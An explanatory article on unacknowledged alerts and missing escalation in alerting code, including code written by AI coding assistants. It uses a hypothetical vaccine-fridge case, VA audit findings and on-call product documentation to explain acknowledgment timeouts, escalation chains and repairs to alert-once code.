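# Unacknowledged alerts and stalled tickets: missing timeouts and escalation in AI-generated alerting code

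## What is an unacknowledged alert, and why does sending a message not settle it?

An unacknowledged alert is a record of something that needs a person's attention but that nobody has yet signalled they are taking charge of. In hospitals, data centres and small clinics, software compares a measurement with a limit and, once the measurement passes the limit, creates an alert and sends somebody a message. Sending the message does not settle the alert, because it may go to a phone on silent or to a person who is asleep while the trouble carries on. Alerting systems for people on call therefore also wait for an answer and, if none comes, tell someone else. An AI model that writes an alerting program from a one-line request can leave out this second part because the request doesn't mention it.

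### The fridge on Saturday morning

In a hypothetical case, a clinic asks a coding assistant, an AI model that writes programs from plain-language instructions: "Text the facilities manager when the vaccine fridge goes above 8°C, and open a ticket." The assistant writes a short program, and the clinic starts using it. At 02:10 on a Saturday the fridge fails, and we assume its temperature passes 8°C within the same minute. The program texts the manager, who is asleep, and opens a ticket. Nobody comes in until 08:00 on Monday, 53 hours and 50 minutes after the failure.

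Whether the vaccine survives depends on which kind is in the fridge. The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine keeps for only 12 hours out of refrigeration, according to NPR (2021). Flu vaccine lasts longer. In a case at the San Diego veterans' hospital that Annette Boyle reported in *U.S. Medicine*, the chief of staff said it lasts seven days from the time the temperature began to rise. The clinic's weekend is longer than 12 hours but shorter than seven days, so somebody has to check the stock and decide, but nobody does so until Monday.

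*VA Medical Facilities Took Steps to Safeguard Refrigerated Pharmaceuticals* (2022), a VA Office of Inspector General audit of the hospitals and clinics that the US government runs for veterans, describes two similar cases. At one clinic, a fridge failed overnight while its monitoring system was set to email an assistant nurse manager, who was away and could not open that mailbox remotely. The clinic lost about $11,000 in drugs and vaccines and had to reschedule three patients' shingles appointments. At another clinic, the monitoring system detected a fridge malfunction at night, and staff left the manager a voicemail. The manager received it the next morning, too late to save about $17,000 of stock.

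### Five events between the fault and the repair

Five things have to happen before the clinic is out of trouble: the program detects the condition, it sends a notification, the notification arrives, a person acknowledges the alert, and the condition ends. Any of the first four can happen without the next.

When the system detects a sensor reading beyond the limit, it creates an *alert*, a record that a condition needs a person's attention. The record lasts until the alert is resolved, but it does not show that anybody knows about the condition. You can conclude even less from the absence of an alert, because detection can fail. At a hospital in Mendocino County, California, the alarm and the compressor of a freezer holding 830 doses of the Moderna vaccine both failed at about 2 a.m. NPR reported that nobody noticed until about 11:45, when a staff member put a hand into the freezer.

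A *notification* is one message about an alert, sent to one person over one channel, so a single alert may produce many notifications. When a program sends a text and gets no error back, that is evidence that a telephone service accepted the message. The clinic's log would show "text sent, 02:10" even if the manager's phone never received it.

*Delivery* is the arrival of the notification on a device. It does not show that anyone read the message or thought it was theirs to deal with. In the San Diego case, a vaccine fridge began to go out of range on 2 October, and the system notified the hospital's engineering and pharmacy groups. Delivery receipts would have shown no fault, because a number of people got the message, but the hospital's director said "they were not the right people, and nobody took action". Nobody had set the system to repeat or escalate its notifications, so it sent nothing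 more. The temperature climbed into the mid-50s Fahrenheit (about 13°C), against a target of 36 to 46°F, and staff went on giving injections from the fridge until they discovered the fault on 13 October. Boyle puts the number of people who received probably ineffective vaccine at 1,540. California Healthline's *Following Refrigerator Glitch At San Diego VA* adds that alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings when there are too many of them, may have played a part.

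*Acknowledgment* is a person's explicit signal that they have taken charge of the alert. It is the first of the five events that identifies who is responsible for the problem. According to *Incidents*, a help page from the on-call software company PagerDuty, the user who acknowledges an incident claims ownership of it and halts any further escalation. (PagerDuty calls the record an "incident" and uses "alert" for something narrower that nobody can acknowledge.) But acknowledging a problem doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. In the most expensive case described by the VA Office of Inspector General, a day-shift pharmacist received the notification and forgot about it. A night-shift pharmacist later received one too and sent a technician to look, but the technician did not follow the procedure and the drugs stayed in the broken fridge, causing a loss of about $302,000. A system that stopped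 sending alerts once someone responded would have stopped while the drugs were still in that fridge.

*Resolution* is the end of the condition that caused the alert, or a recorded decision to close it. The condition can end while the alert stays open. Pharmacy staff at one VA facility left a fridge door open, closed it after the alarm, and did not clear the alert in the monitoring software. Later the same day somebody left the door open again. Because the first alert was still open, the software did not raise a second one, and the facility lost about $102,000 of drugs. Three patients received compromised doses. Even when a fridge is cold again, its contents may not be fit to use. The CDC, the US public health agency, tells clinics never to leave vaccines in a nonfunctioning unit after the temperature has gone out of range, so a person has to move them to another fridge.

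In the constructed case, the system detects the problem and sends a text at 02:10, and the phone, if it is on, probably receives it seconds later. Then nothing happens for more than two days. The ticket lasts longer than a text, which newer messages push down the screen, but it helps only if someone opens its list. By Saturday afternoon it is a *stalled ticket*: a work item that is still open, has no one acting on it, and triggers no further notice.

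### How much of the loss comes from unanswered messages

The VA audit, the nearest thing to a count, covered 142 reports of refrigerated drug losses from the 2021 fiscal year. In 52 of them (about 37 percent), staff had not responded to and resolved the monitoring system's alerts. Those 52 cases cost about $1.1 million, out of about $1.7 million in reported losses for the year. Only nine reports described an installed monitoring system that was not configured correctly to notify staff, so the larger weakness was in what happened after an alert was sent.

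The auditors counted losses, so the 142 reports don't show how many unanswered notifications did no harm, and the auditors found that facilities underreported. The group of 52 includes people who never saw a message as well as people who saw it and forgot or responded badly, so an acknowledgment timeout would have helped some of them but not others. The losses are also small compared with the $1.4 billion that the VA spent on refrigerated drugs that year.

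From a sample of eight facilities, the auditors estimated that every VA facility had a monitoring system with "cascading" notifications, which go to several people in turn. They also estimated that 80 percent had no written standard for how quickly staff should respond, though with so small a sample they were confident only that the share was at least 52 percent. A facility could therefore have escalation nominally in place without having decided how long an alert may wait for an answer. According to the audit, alarms should persist until the administrative officer on duty acknowledges them, but 112 of 170 facilities used one of two products that, the auditors warn, stop sending notifications if nobody resets the alert.

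### From the pager to the escalation chain

The remedy grew out of the on-call rota, a schedule that names who must answer at which hours. Doctors in New York carried pagers from 1950, and a basic pager could only receive: it had no transmitter, so the sender could not learn whether the message had arrived, let alone whether anyone was coming. Someone had to wait for the doctor to ring back and try another name if the call never came. Computer operations worked in much the same way half a century later. O'Farrell (2013), in *Who's On Call?*, recalls that at the hosting company Loudcloud in 2001 a small team watched alarms on big screens, paged the administrator on duty, and went on to the developers if the administrator could not fix the fault. They did it with emails, phone calls and written duty rosters, and made mistakes. (O'Farrell was announcing his firm's investment in PagerDuty, so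 he had a reason to make the old way sound bad.)

Machines took over this work piece by piece. RACO's *70 years of reliability* dates the alarm-equipment maker's first microprocessor-controlled autodialler to 1981. It reported alarms over ordinary phone lines in a synthesised voice. A patent document held by the European Patent Office describes a device that sounds an alarm at set times and, if the user does not close a switch within a specified period, telephones a list of numbers with a recorded message. It redials until someone answers or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. This device already had both parts of the later pattern, a time limit for responding and other people to call. In the documentation for Nagios, a program that monitors servers, escalation depends on the number of notifications. The first two about a fault go to the administrators, and from the third onwards they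 also go to the managers. In 2013 O'Farrell described a PagerDuty policy that passes an alert from the primary engineer to a secondary one if the primary does not answer within 20 minutes. Automatic escalation is now an ordinary feature, and Atlassian's *What is an escalation policy?* lists it alongside escalation by seniority and by expertise.

The *acknowledgment timeout* is how long a recipient has to acknowledge an alert before the system notifies the next level. The *escalation chain* is the ordered list of people or schedules to notify, with a timeout for each level. With a two-person chain and O'Farrell's 20 minutes, the system would have messaged the clinic's second contact at 02:30 on Saturday. No chain helps during a *coverage gap*, when nobody on the schedule can be reached.

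A *re-alert* is a new notification about an alert that somebody acknowledged but did not resolve within a set time. *Re-escalation* means running the whole escalation chain again, because it ended without an answer or because an acknowledged alert has stayed unresolved. PagerDuty's terms can be confusing. It calls the wait before the next level the "escalation timeout" and uses "acknowledgement timeout" for the later wait, after which an acknowledged but unresolved incident becomes active again.

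### A request carried out to the letter

The clinic's program is *alert-once code*, which sends one notification and has no step that checks for an answer. It is also *generated code*, meaning code that an AI model wrote from a natural-language request. The fault is older than such models. In San Diego, people had left a monitoring system without repeats or escalation. But commercial on-call software usually has a settings page with a field for a second contact, and if the field is empty, the buyer has at least a hint that something is missing. A clinic that receives a finished program from a coding assistant has no such field to look at.

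The program fails to meet an *unstated requirement*, behaviour that the request never mentions but that its purpose calls for. Ordinary checks may not catch the omission. A *visible test*, which the coding model can see while it works, might give the program a fridge reading of 9°C and confirm that one text goes out and one ticket opens. The clinic's program would pass that test, but it would fail a *hidden test*, which the model cannot see, if that test gave the same reading, let 20 minutes pass on a simulated clock with no reply, and checked for a message to somebody else.

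People text a facilities manager about a fridge to get someone to the vaccine while it can still be saved. Judged by that purpose, the program failed on its first night of use. On a literal reading, the code is not wrong, because the clinic asked for a text and a ticket and got both. If it wanted someone to chase the manager, it could have said so.

The second reading is more natural, but it needs a limit. Ordering a new fridge would also serve the clinic's purpose, yet few people would call a program buggy for not doing so. Failing to wait for an answer is more reasonably called a bug, because the text then achieves its purpose only if the manager happens to be awake. Even so, the request doesn't specify the fix. It names one person, gives no second number, and doesn't say how long is too long to wait at ten past two in the morning. The coding assistant could have worked out that something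 was missing, but it would have had to ask or guess what to add.

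## How does an escalation chain work, step by step?

To follow up with the facilities manager and then try somebody else, the clinic's program would need a list of people, a deadline for each, and a recurring check for missed deadlines. For example, the list could be the manager, a deputy and the clinic's director, with 5, 10 and 15 minutes to answer, respectively. For each alert, the program would also have to record how far down the list it has gone and whether anybody has taken the alert on.

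### States and transitions

Programmers usually write an escalation chain as a *state machine*, in which an alert is in exactly one state at a time and only certain events move it to another. Five states are enough. A new alert is *triggered*. It is *notified at level n* while the system waits for an answer from the nth person on the list. From there it can become *acknowledged* or *resolved*. If the timeout runs out and nobody is left to try, the alert is *exhausted*.

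| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | None needed: the system messages the first person at once | Notified at level 1 |
| Notified at level n | Somebody acknowledges | Acknowledged |
| Notified at level n | The timeout runs out, or the recipient declines, and the chain has a level n + 1 | Notified at level n + 1 |
| Notified at the last level | The timeout runs out and a repeat remains | Notified at level 1 |
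| Notified at the last level | The timeout runs out and no repeat remains | Exhausted |
| Acknowledged | The alert stays unresolved past a set time (a re-alert), or the fault recurs | Notified again |
| Exhausted | Somebody answers late | Acknowledged |
| Exhausted | The system restarts the chain or passes the alert to another chain | Notified at level 1 |
| Any state except resolved | The condition ends, or somebody closes the record | Resolved |

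In pseudocode, a half-English sketch of a program, the core of this takes about fifteen lines:

```
when a condition needs attention:
    create alert; alert.round = 1
    go_to_level(alert, 1)

go_to_level(alert, n):
    alert.state = "notified"; alert.level = n
    alert.deadline = now + timeout[n]
    send(person[n], alert)

every 10 seconds, for each alert in state "notified":
    if now >= alert.deadline:
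        if alert.level < last_level: go_to_level(alert, alert.level + 1)
        else if alert.round < max_rounds: alert.round += 1; go_to_level(alert, 1)
        else: alert.state = "exhausted"; last_resort(alert)

when P acknowledges an alert in state "notified" or "exhausted":
    alert.state = "acknowledged"; alert.owner = P
when the condition ends or somebody closes the alert: alert.state = "resolved"
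```

The clinic's program has an equivalent of the `send` line and a line that opens a ticket. It has no deadline or loop, so none of its code can run at 02:15.

`go_to_level` sets the deadline before it sends the message, so if the text-message service returns an error and the function stops there, the alert still has a deadline and the deputy still gets a message five minutes later. If the function sent the message first, the same error would leave an alert that no check ever picks up. The deadline also has to be stored somewhere other than memory so that it survives a restart of the program. The acknowledgment code accepts an answer from anyone on the chain, at any level and even after the chain has run out, so a manager who wakes at 02:50 can still take charge.

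The sketch leaves out re-alerts and the option to decline an alert. According to PagerTree's *Escalation Policies*, the documentation for another on-call product, a recipient can reject an alert, and the next person is notified immediately. A manager who is abroad could pass the fridge alert to the deputy at 02:11 instead of letting the five minutes run out.

### What the timeout measures

The number of minutes a user enters beside a level is the time a responder has to act, according to PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics*, though it is easy to misread as a delay before the message goes out. PagerDuty notifies level 1 as soon as an incident triggers and has no setting to postpone that first notification. The responder can stop the timer by acknowledging, resolving or reassigning the incident.

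A programmer who made this misreading would build a subtly faulty chain. The program would wait 5 minutes and text the manager at 02:15, wait 10 more and text the deputy at 02:25, then wait 15 more and text the director at 02:40. Each text goes out late. Because the program has used all three numbers as delays before the texts, it has none left for how long to wait for the director's response, and the chain ends as soon as it texts the director.

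Read correctly, the same numbers give this timetable for Saturday morning:

- 02:10: the fridge fails and the manager gets a text.
- 02:15: the manager has not answered, and the deputy gets a text.
- 02:25: the deputy has not answered, and the director gets a text.
- 02:40: the director has not answered, and the alert is exhausted.

PagerTree describes a chain with the same three timeouts. In one of its examples, nobody answers at level 1 and the person at level 2 acknowledges the alert in the seventh minute, which would be 02:17 for the fridge. The program would then stop without alerting the director. If the fridge held the Moderna vaccine, which can spend 12 hours out of refrigeration, the deputy would have until 14:10 to move it.

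PagerDuty's default timeout is 30 minutes. Users can shorten it to one minute for a level with a single target (a person or a schedule) and to three minutes for a level with several. With the default, the fridge alert would reach the deputy at 02:40 and the director at 03:10, and the chain would end at 03:40. PagerDuty allows up to 20 levels and recommends at least two, but a customer can still set up a single level with no repeats. That policy would alert the manager through their registered contact methods and then stop, which is only a little better than what the clinic's program does.

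In PagerDuty, acknowledgment stops the chain, but PagerDuty follows the policy again if the fault triggers again. In other products, acknowledgment may not stop the chain. Atlassian's *Create, edit, delete an escalation policy* describes some rules that notify the next person if the alert is "not acknowledged" and others that do so if it is "not closed".

Correcting the chain while an alert is running may have no effect on that alert. PagerDuty takes a snapshot of the policy when an incident triggers and uses it until the incident ends. If someone at the clinic replaced a wrongly listed director at 02:20, the 02:25 message would still go to the person originally listed. To change that, they would have to reassign the incident to the corrected policy. The monitoring-software company Grafana also freezes the steps, but its software looks up who is on duty only when a step runs, according to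 its *Best practices for escalation chains*, so a change to the rota takes effect immediately.

### After the last level

PagerTree documents three things that can happen once nobody at the last level has answered, in a fixed order. It first *repeats* the chain from level 1, up to three times if the team has asked for that. It then *reassigns* the alert to another destination, such as an executive team with a chain of its own. If the team has set up neither, or has used up both, the alert goes into a state that PagerTree calls "dropped". In the worked example with no repeats and no second destination, this happens at minute 30, or 02:40 for the fridge. (An empty schedule leads to the same state at minute 0.)

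The other products also cap the repeats. If each pass through the clinic's chain takes 30 minutes and the next starts immediately, the caps give the following times on Saturday.

| Product | Most repeats | Fridge chain runs out at | Other documented endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerTree | 3 | 04:10 | Reassign, then drop |
| Grafana | 5 | 05:10 | Message a whole channel, or resolve automatically |
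| PagerDuty | 9 | 07:10 | Leave the incident with the last person |
| Atlassian | 20 | 12:40 | Close the alert automatically |

Under all of these settings, PagerDuty stops notifying people at least an hour and a half before the Moderna vaccine's limit, and long before anyone arrives on Monday. A longer gap between passes would make the notifications continue for longer. PagerDuty leaves the incident assigned to the last user, so anyone who opened the list on Saturday afternoon would see the director's name beside an incident the director never agreed to take.

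A chain that ends this way still has the fault it was meant to fix. The clinic's program sends one message at 02:10 and schedules nothing more. The three-level chain sends three messages and has nothing scheduled from 02:40. In both cases the fridge is warm, the record is open, and no one will get another notice. Extra levels only make this outcome less likely.

Closing the alert automatically can make things worse. Datadog, another monitoring company, describes an option in *Escalation Policies* to mark an unanswered page "Resolved" after all escalation steps and repeats have run. Atlassian's automatic closing works even on acknowledged alerts. With automatic closing on, the clinic's list would show no open alert at 02:41. Closing old alerts is still reasonable because an open one can block the next, as happened when staff twice left the VA fridge door open.

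Whether closing the alert helps the clinic depends on how its program detects the condition. If the program creates an alert for any reading above 8°C when no alert is open, the next reading after the closure restarts the chain, and this cycle repeats for as long as the fridge stays warm. If the program creates an alert only when the temperature rises past 8°C, a fridge that stays warm triggers no new alerts, so the clinic receives no warning for the rest of the weekend and its records show no open alert.

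Handing the alert to another chain is more promising, provided that chain has different people in it. *Reassigning escalation paths*, from the on-call company incident.io, describes a step that ends the current escalation as "Expired" and starts a new one at the first level of another path. The software evaluates the new path's branches at handover, so an alert that began during the working day can go to the out-of-hours team in the evening. But the new path also ends, and after 10 reassignments the escalation expires permanently.

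Grafana caps repeats to prevent infinite loops and advises that every chain should "end definitively". That seems sensible for a disk space warning but is harder to defend for a vaccine fridge, and the VA's own rule is that alarms should persist until the officer on duty acknowledges them. The clinic could instead run three quick passes until 03:40, then one an hour until somebody acknowledges the alert or the fridge is cold. That would add about 50 passes before Monday morning, any one of which could reach someone who is awake.

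### The chance that nobody answers

Assume that the manager acknowledges within the timeout 70 percent of the time, the deputy 80 percent and the director 90 percent. If their answers are independent of each other, the chance that nobody answers is the product of the three chances of silence:

(1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006

With the manager alone, 300 alerts in 1,000 go unanswered. The deputy brings that down to 60 and the director to 6.

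Texting all three people at 02:10 would be quicker and give the same calculated chance that nobody answers, but it would wake three people for every alert, while the chain wakes 1 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 1.36 on average. Answer rates would probably fall too, because a person who knows that others have the same message may leave it to them. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* cites this "bystander effect" and the wish to interrupt fewer people as the reasons a single engineer covers each of the company's on-call shifts. PagerDuty also warns that notifying too many users can confuse people about who owns an incident. The San Diego fridge's alerts reached several people who did nothing, which is consistent with that concern.

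The figure of 0.006 relies on independence, and the levels of a chain usually have something in common. They may all depend on one phone network, one internet connection or one computer. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a single fault of this kind blocks every level. The chance that nobody answers becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 = 0.02588, or about 0.026

which is more than four times as high, and the shared fault accounts for about 77 percent of it. The chain is still well worth having, since the manager alone would miss about 31 alerts in 100 under the same assumption. But more people no longer help much. A fourth person who answers 90 percent of the time would lower the figure from 0.026 to 0.021, and no number of people could bring it below 0.02. Halving the shared fault to 1 percent, with the original three people, would lower it to 0.016.

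Engineers in more dangerous industries call this problem common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk assessments that such failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable, because they can defeat built-in redundancy.

On-call software has outages as well. According to PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025), a failure in one of the company's message queues disrupted or delayed incoming events for some US customers. PagerDuty may have rejected some events, and its outgoing notifications were also degraded. Having 20 escalation levels instead of two did not improve a customer's chances of getting a new event accepted.

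One April 10, a Datadog outage delayed messages to eleven services for about 56 minutes, among them PagerDuty, Slack, Microsoft Teams and Opsgenie. A clinic that used several of these as backups for one another would have had no backup, because they all depended on Datadog to send the alerts. According to Datadog's *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie*, the company later re-sent most of the delayed messages but not the queued PagerDuty pages and Slack notifications, because it judged them no longer actionable. Those could have included an alert about a fridge that failed in the first minute and would still have been warm when the outage ended.

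The 2 percent figure is an assumption. It amounts to more than seven days a year, which would be a poor record for a commercial alerting service. If the chance of the shared fault were only 0.1 percent, the total would be about 0.007, and unanswered messages would again be the main problem. The two causes contribute equally when the chance of the shared fault is about 0.6 percent, or about 52 hours a year.

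A home-made program could easily be down for longer than that if somebody switches off the computer or the texting account runs out of credit. A power cut that stops the fridge can also stop the clinic's router, so the relevant figure is the chance of a blocked channel *given that the fridge has failed*, which can be much higher than the yearly average.

The answer rates are just as uncertain, and all three could be lower at ten past two on a Saturday morning. If each were half as high, the chance that nobody would answer, even with a working phone network, would be 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.55, or about 0.21. Unanswered calls would then be a bigger concern for the clinic than a network failure.

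Repeating the chain helps when a shared fault is temporary. If a 56-minute outage had begun at 02:10, it would have blocked the passes that started at 02:10 and 02:40, but the pass at 03:10 would have got through.

### Short and long timeouts

A short timeout reaches the next person sooner but more often disturbs people who weren't needed. Suppose the manager acknowledges 50 percent of alerts within one minute, 70 percent within five minutes and 75 percent within 30 minutes. A one-minute timeout would wake the deputy for 50 percent of alerts, and a five-minute timeout for 30 percent. A 30-minute timeout would only reduce that to 25 percent, and for those alerts the deputy would start 25 minutes later than with a five-minute timeout.

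Short timeouts can also make the first person less likely to answer. PagerDuty users set their own reminders, such as an immediate text and a phone call some minutes later. PagerDuty warns that if the policy escalates after five minutes, a reminder set for the fifth minute or later never goes out. A manager who sleeps through texts but wakes to phone calls might never get the call. Grafana's basic pattern gives the first person another chance. It notifies the person on call, waits 5 minutes, notifies the same person again by a more insistent method, and waits 10 minutes before notifying the backup.

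The acceptable delay depends on how quickly harm occurs. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. The chapter bases the shorter time on an availability target. A service that must work 99.99 percent of the time in a quarter can be down for only about 13 minutes in that period, so someone has to respond within minutes. The clinic's chain would be too slow for such a service because it doesn't reach the third person until minute 15.

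This is more than fast enough for the fridge. With PagerDuty's 30-minute default, the chain would finish its first pass at 03:40, with ten and a half hours of the Moderna limit left. A coding assistant guessing the clinic's timeout could have picked 5 minutes or 30 with little harm, but with no timeout at all, the alert could go unanswered all weekend.

Grafana suggests waits of 1 minute for urgent alerts, 5 for standard ones, 15 for lower priorities and 30 to 60 for informational ones. It advises teams to start with longer waits and shorten them based on actual response times. This requires recording how quickly somebody first acknowledges an alert, how many steps run before anyone responds, and how many alerts escalated without needing a person. If many steps usually run before anyone responds, Grafana advises shortening the waits or adding more ways of reaching people. The clinic's program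 couldn't supply the first two figures because it has no way to register a response.

### A physics laboratory and a factory

Grigat, Masson and Schumann (2026), in *Doberman*, describe open-source software that physicists at the University of Freiburg use to monitor temperatures, pressures and liquid levels in their experiments. They write that many laboratories of this size rely on ad hoc scripts or have no unified system. Those laboratories are in much the same position as the clinic.

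Doberman escalates based on the number of messages sent, whereas PagerDuty escalates based on the minutes elapsed. Each Doberman alarm has a base level and an escalation level, and the escalation level rises when the software has sent a set number of messages without the alarm clearing. As the level rises, the recipients can change from "shifters", who handle routine operation, to "experts", and the channel can change between email, text message and automated phone call. After each message, Doberman silences the alarm for a set time to prevent a flood of messages. The wait before escalation is therefore roughly the number of messages multiplied by the silent period, so three messages with ten minutes of silence after each would take about half an hour.

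The software also handles power cuts that shut down the alarm system itself. The main server regularly updates a file on a remote computer, perhaps at another institution, and a small program there raises an alarm if the updates stop. Texts and phone calls go through two different companies, so a fault at one need not block both.

One of the experiments is a gamma-ray detector in an underground laboratory in the Swiss Jura, which has no permanent staff on site and needs a steady supply of liquid nitrogen. Grigat and colleagues report that it ran for several years without unscheduled downtime. They are describing their own software, and they don't say how many alarms there were or how many had to escalate. Doberman also refills the nitrogen automatically, which probably prevented some downtime without anyone having to respond to an alarm.

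At AtlasIED, a manufacturer in Texas, a stopped machine in an out-of-the-way corner of the factory could go unnoticed for up to 30 minutes. According to Automation World's *Closing The Alerting Gap On Automated Lines*, the company connected 10 automated lines to software that repeats an alert every minute, notifies a supervisor after 30 minutes and notifies the plant manager after an hour. AtlasIED reported less downtime and fewer full machine resets afterwards, though the article gives no figures for either. The factory sent 35 alerts in one 24-hour period, some from machines and some from supervisors.

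Both systems keep sending alerts until the fault clears, even if someone says "I'm on it" and then forgets. Either one would have sent another notification to the VA pharmacist who received one and forgot about it. But they also keep sending messages to someone who is already on the way to the machine.

The factory's timings also suggest that repeating the alert matters more there than escalating it. On AtlasIED's injection-moulding machines, a 20-minute stoppage can force a full reset, and the whole interruption can last an hour to an hour and a half. The supervisor is alerted after 30 minutes, which is too late to prevent the reset. To avoid it, one of the people on the floor has to respond to the alert, which they receive about 30 times before the supervisor is told.

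## Where does code that alerts once lose the alert, and what repairs it?

The clinic's program can text the manager and open a ticket in about a dozen lines, and most of those lines can lose the alert. The Python function below is an invented example, not the output of a coding assistant. A scheduler runs it once a minute.

```
 1  already_alerted = False
 2
 3  def check_fridge():
 4      global already_alerted
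 5      temp = read_sensor()
 6      if temp > 8 and not already_alerted:
 7          try:
 8              sms.send(MANAGER, f"Vaccine fridge at {temp} °C")
 9              log("text sent")
10          except SmsError as e:
11              log(f"text failed: {e}")
12          tickets.create("Vaccine fridge above 8 °C")
13          already_alerted = True
14      elif temp <= 8:
15          already_alerted = False
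```

At 02:10 on Saturday, line 5 reads a temperature above 8°C. Line 8 passes a text to the messaging company, line 12 opens the ticket and line 13 sets a flag. At 02:11 the fridge is still warm, but the flag makes the test on line 6 fail. Line 14 doesn't apply either, so the function ends without doing anything. The function runs about 3,230 times between the failure and Monday at 08:00, and only the first run has any effect.

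The error handling on lines 7 to 11 and the flag both help to lose the alert. The error handling keeps a texting fault from crashing the program, and the flag keeps the manager from getting a text every minute. Both are sensible precautions, so a reviewer might well approve this code.

### "Text sent"

Line 9 writes "text sent" as soon as line 8 finishes without an error, so the clinic learns very little from that entry. According to *Describing SMS and MMS Message Statuses*, a help page from the messaging provider Twilio, a new message starts as "accepted" or "queued", which both mean only that Twilio has received the request. "Sent" means that the next company along the route has accepted the message. "Delivered" means that the carrier has confirmed delivery and, where possible, that the phone has too.

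The reply to line 8 can contain only the first of these statuses. Twilio reports later changes through a *status callback*, a request to a web address that the customer's program provides. The function provides no such address, so it would never receive an "undelivered" status.

Callbacks would improve the program, but it can't rely on them. A text can stay at "sent" permanently if the carrier sends no further updates. SignalWire, another provider, warns that callbacks can arrive late or fail silently, and tells customers not to make time-critical actions depend on them. A program that waited for an "undelivered" status before trying the deputy could wait all weekend. WhatsApp messages can also produce a "read" status, which Twilio does not list for texts, but a manager can read a message at ten past two and go back to sleep without acting on it.

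The repair is to store the acknowledgment in a separate field that only a person's action, such as replying "OK", can fill. A delivery status of "failed" or "undelivered" is still a reason to try someone else before the five minutes are up, but a status of "delivered" should not extend the wait.

### The flag that stops the reminders

Line 13 is meant to prevent duplicates, but the flag records only that a message was sent, so it blocks both a pointless repeat at 02:11 and a useful reminder at 02:15.

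The program should instead store a *next-action time*, which is when it must next act on the alert. At 02:10 it texts the manager and sets the next-action time to 02:15. Until then it sends nothing, so the manager gets no duplicates. At 02:15, if nobody has acknowledged the alert, it texts the deputy and sets a new time.

Some monitoring products use a simpler version that resends the same notification at a fixed interval. Prometheus, an open-source monitoring program, has used a default of four hours, so the manager would get reminders at 06:10 and 10:10 before the Moderna vaccine's 12 hours run out at 14:10. Last9, a commercial service, repeats every hour by default, so the manager would get 11 reminders in that time. These repeats help if the manager wakes up, but they don't reach anyone else unless somebody has configured other recipients.

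Last9 also offers "notify-once" as a deliberate setting, and two recent systems from particle physics show when that might be reasonable. *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) describes software that checks the health of particle detectors. The software sends one notification when a detector channel develops a lasting fault, and another only if the fault clears and later returns. In a demonstration on simulated data, a first run of the alerting code raised seven notifications and a second run raised none, which confirmed that the duplicate suppression worked. The notifications went to a file, so nobody had to respond to them.

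Benslama developed the ARGUS code with the help of an AI system from Anthropic and reviewed all of it himself. He doesn't say which parts the AI system drafted. He lists a richer escalation policy among his plans, so the missing follow-up is a limitation he knows about, and there is little basis for treating it as an AI model's oversight. It may also do little harm, because a noisy channel can often wait until morning and a physicist who missed the message could still see the fault on the website where ARGUS displays its findings.

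The second system monitors a neutrino detector near the Taishan nuclear power plant in China. The detector's liquid has to stay at about −50°C. As Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *Implementation of a Low-Temperature Monitoring and Alarm System*, the system gives each temperature probe a status code of 0 for normal, 1 for a deviation of more than half a degree and 2 for more than one degree. It raises an alarm only when the code goes up, so a probe that reaches level 2 and stays there triggers no further alarm. The system sends its messages by email and through a workplace chat app. The paper describes no step that passes an unanswered alarm to someone else, and it doesn't mention any use of AI to write the code.

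With two levels, the Taishan rule would at least give the clinic a second text if the fridge went from warm to very warm. The system also masks alarms from the same probe at the same temperature for 12 hours. For a fridge holding the Moderna vaccine, that would delay a repeat alarm until 14:10, when the limit runs out.

Even with this mask, one probe that was persistently a little too warm accounted for 66 of the 191 level-2 alarms over 53 days, presumably because its readings kept dipping below the threshold and recrossing it. A team that gets so many alarms from one probe has good reason to want fewer messages. Huang and colleagues also measured a response time of under 52 milliseconds, but this covers only the time between the status change and the system sending the alarm. They don't report how long a person took to respond.

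### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Removing the flag and letting the program send a text every minute would not fully fix the problem, as a costly morning at the trading firm Knight Capital shows. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an obsolete function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

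From about 8:01 on 1 August 2012, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff emails that named the order-routing software and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them. In the 45 minutes after the opening, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

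Knight's system sent frequent emails almost an hour and a half before the damage, but they went to a group, and the system did not require anyone in it to answer. If Knight had treated the first email as an alert and run the clinic's three-level chain on it, the third person would have received a message at 8:16, 74 minutes before the damage began. That might not have been enough, because somebody would still have had to work out what an error about a function abandoned nine years earlier meant, and the SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. But an acknowledgment timeout would at least have brought the error to the attention of one identifiable person.

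The case also shows that an escalation chain is useful only after someone has decided which messages are alerts. Knight's main risk monitor had the opposite problem to the emails. It displayed the growing positions to anyone watching but generated no automated alerts.

### A timer that disappears

A programmer who notices the missing follow-up might add one line after line 9:

```
Timer(300, text_deputy).start()
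```

This starts a 300-second countdown and then texts the deputy, unless other code cancels it. The countdown exists only in the program's memory, so it is lost if the program stops, for example when the computer installs an update and restarts at 02:12.

The flag is in memory too, so the restart also resets it to `False`. The fridge is still warm on the function's next run, so it texts the manager again, accidentally sending a reminder. A programmer might save the flag to a file to prevent these duplicates, but a restart would then erase the countdown and keep the flag, and the manager would get no reminder. ARGUS also keeps its record of past alerts in permanent storage. That is right for suppressing duplicates, but any reminders need equally permanent storage.

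The repair is to store the time of the next action in a database and have a *worker*, a small loop that runs every few seconds, look for alerts that are due. If the restart takes until 02:20, the worker finds an alert that was due at 02:15 and texts the deputy five minutes late. The worker should calculate the following deadline from the current time. Otherwise, a computer that was off for an hour would text everyone on the chain in quick succession when it came back on.

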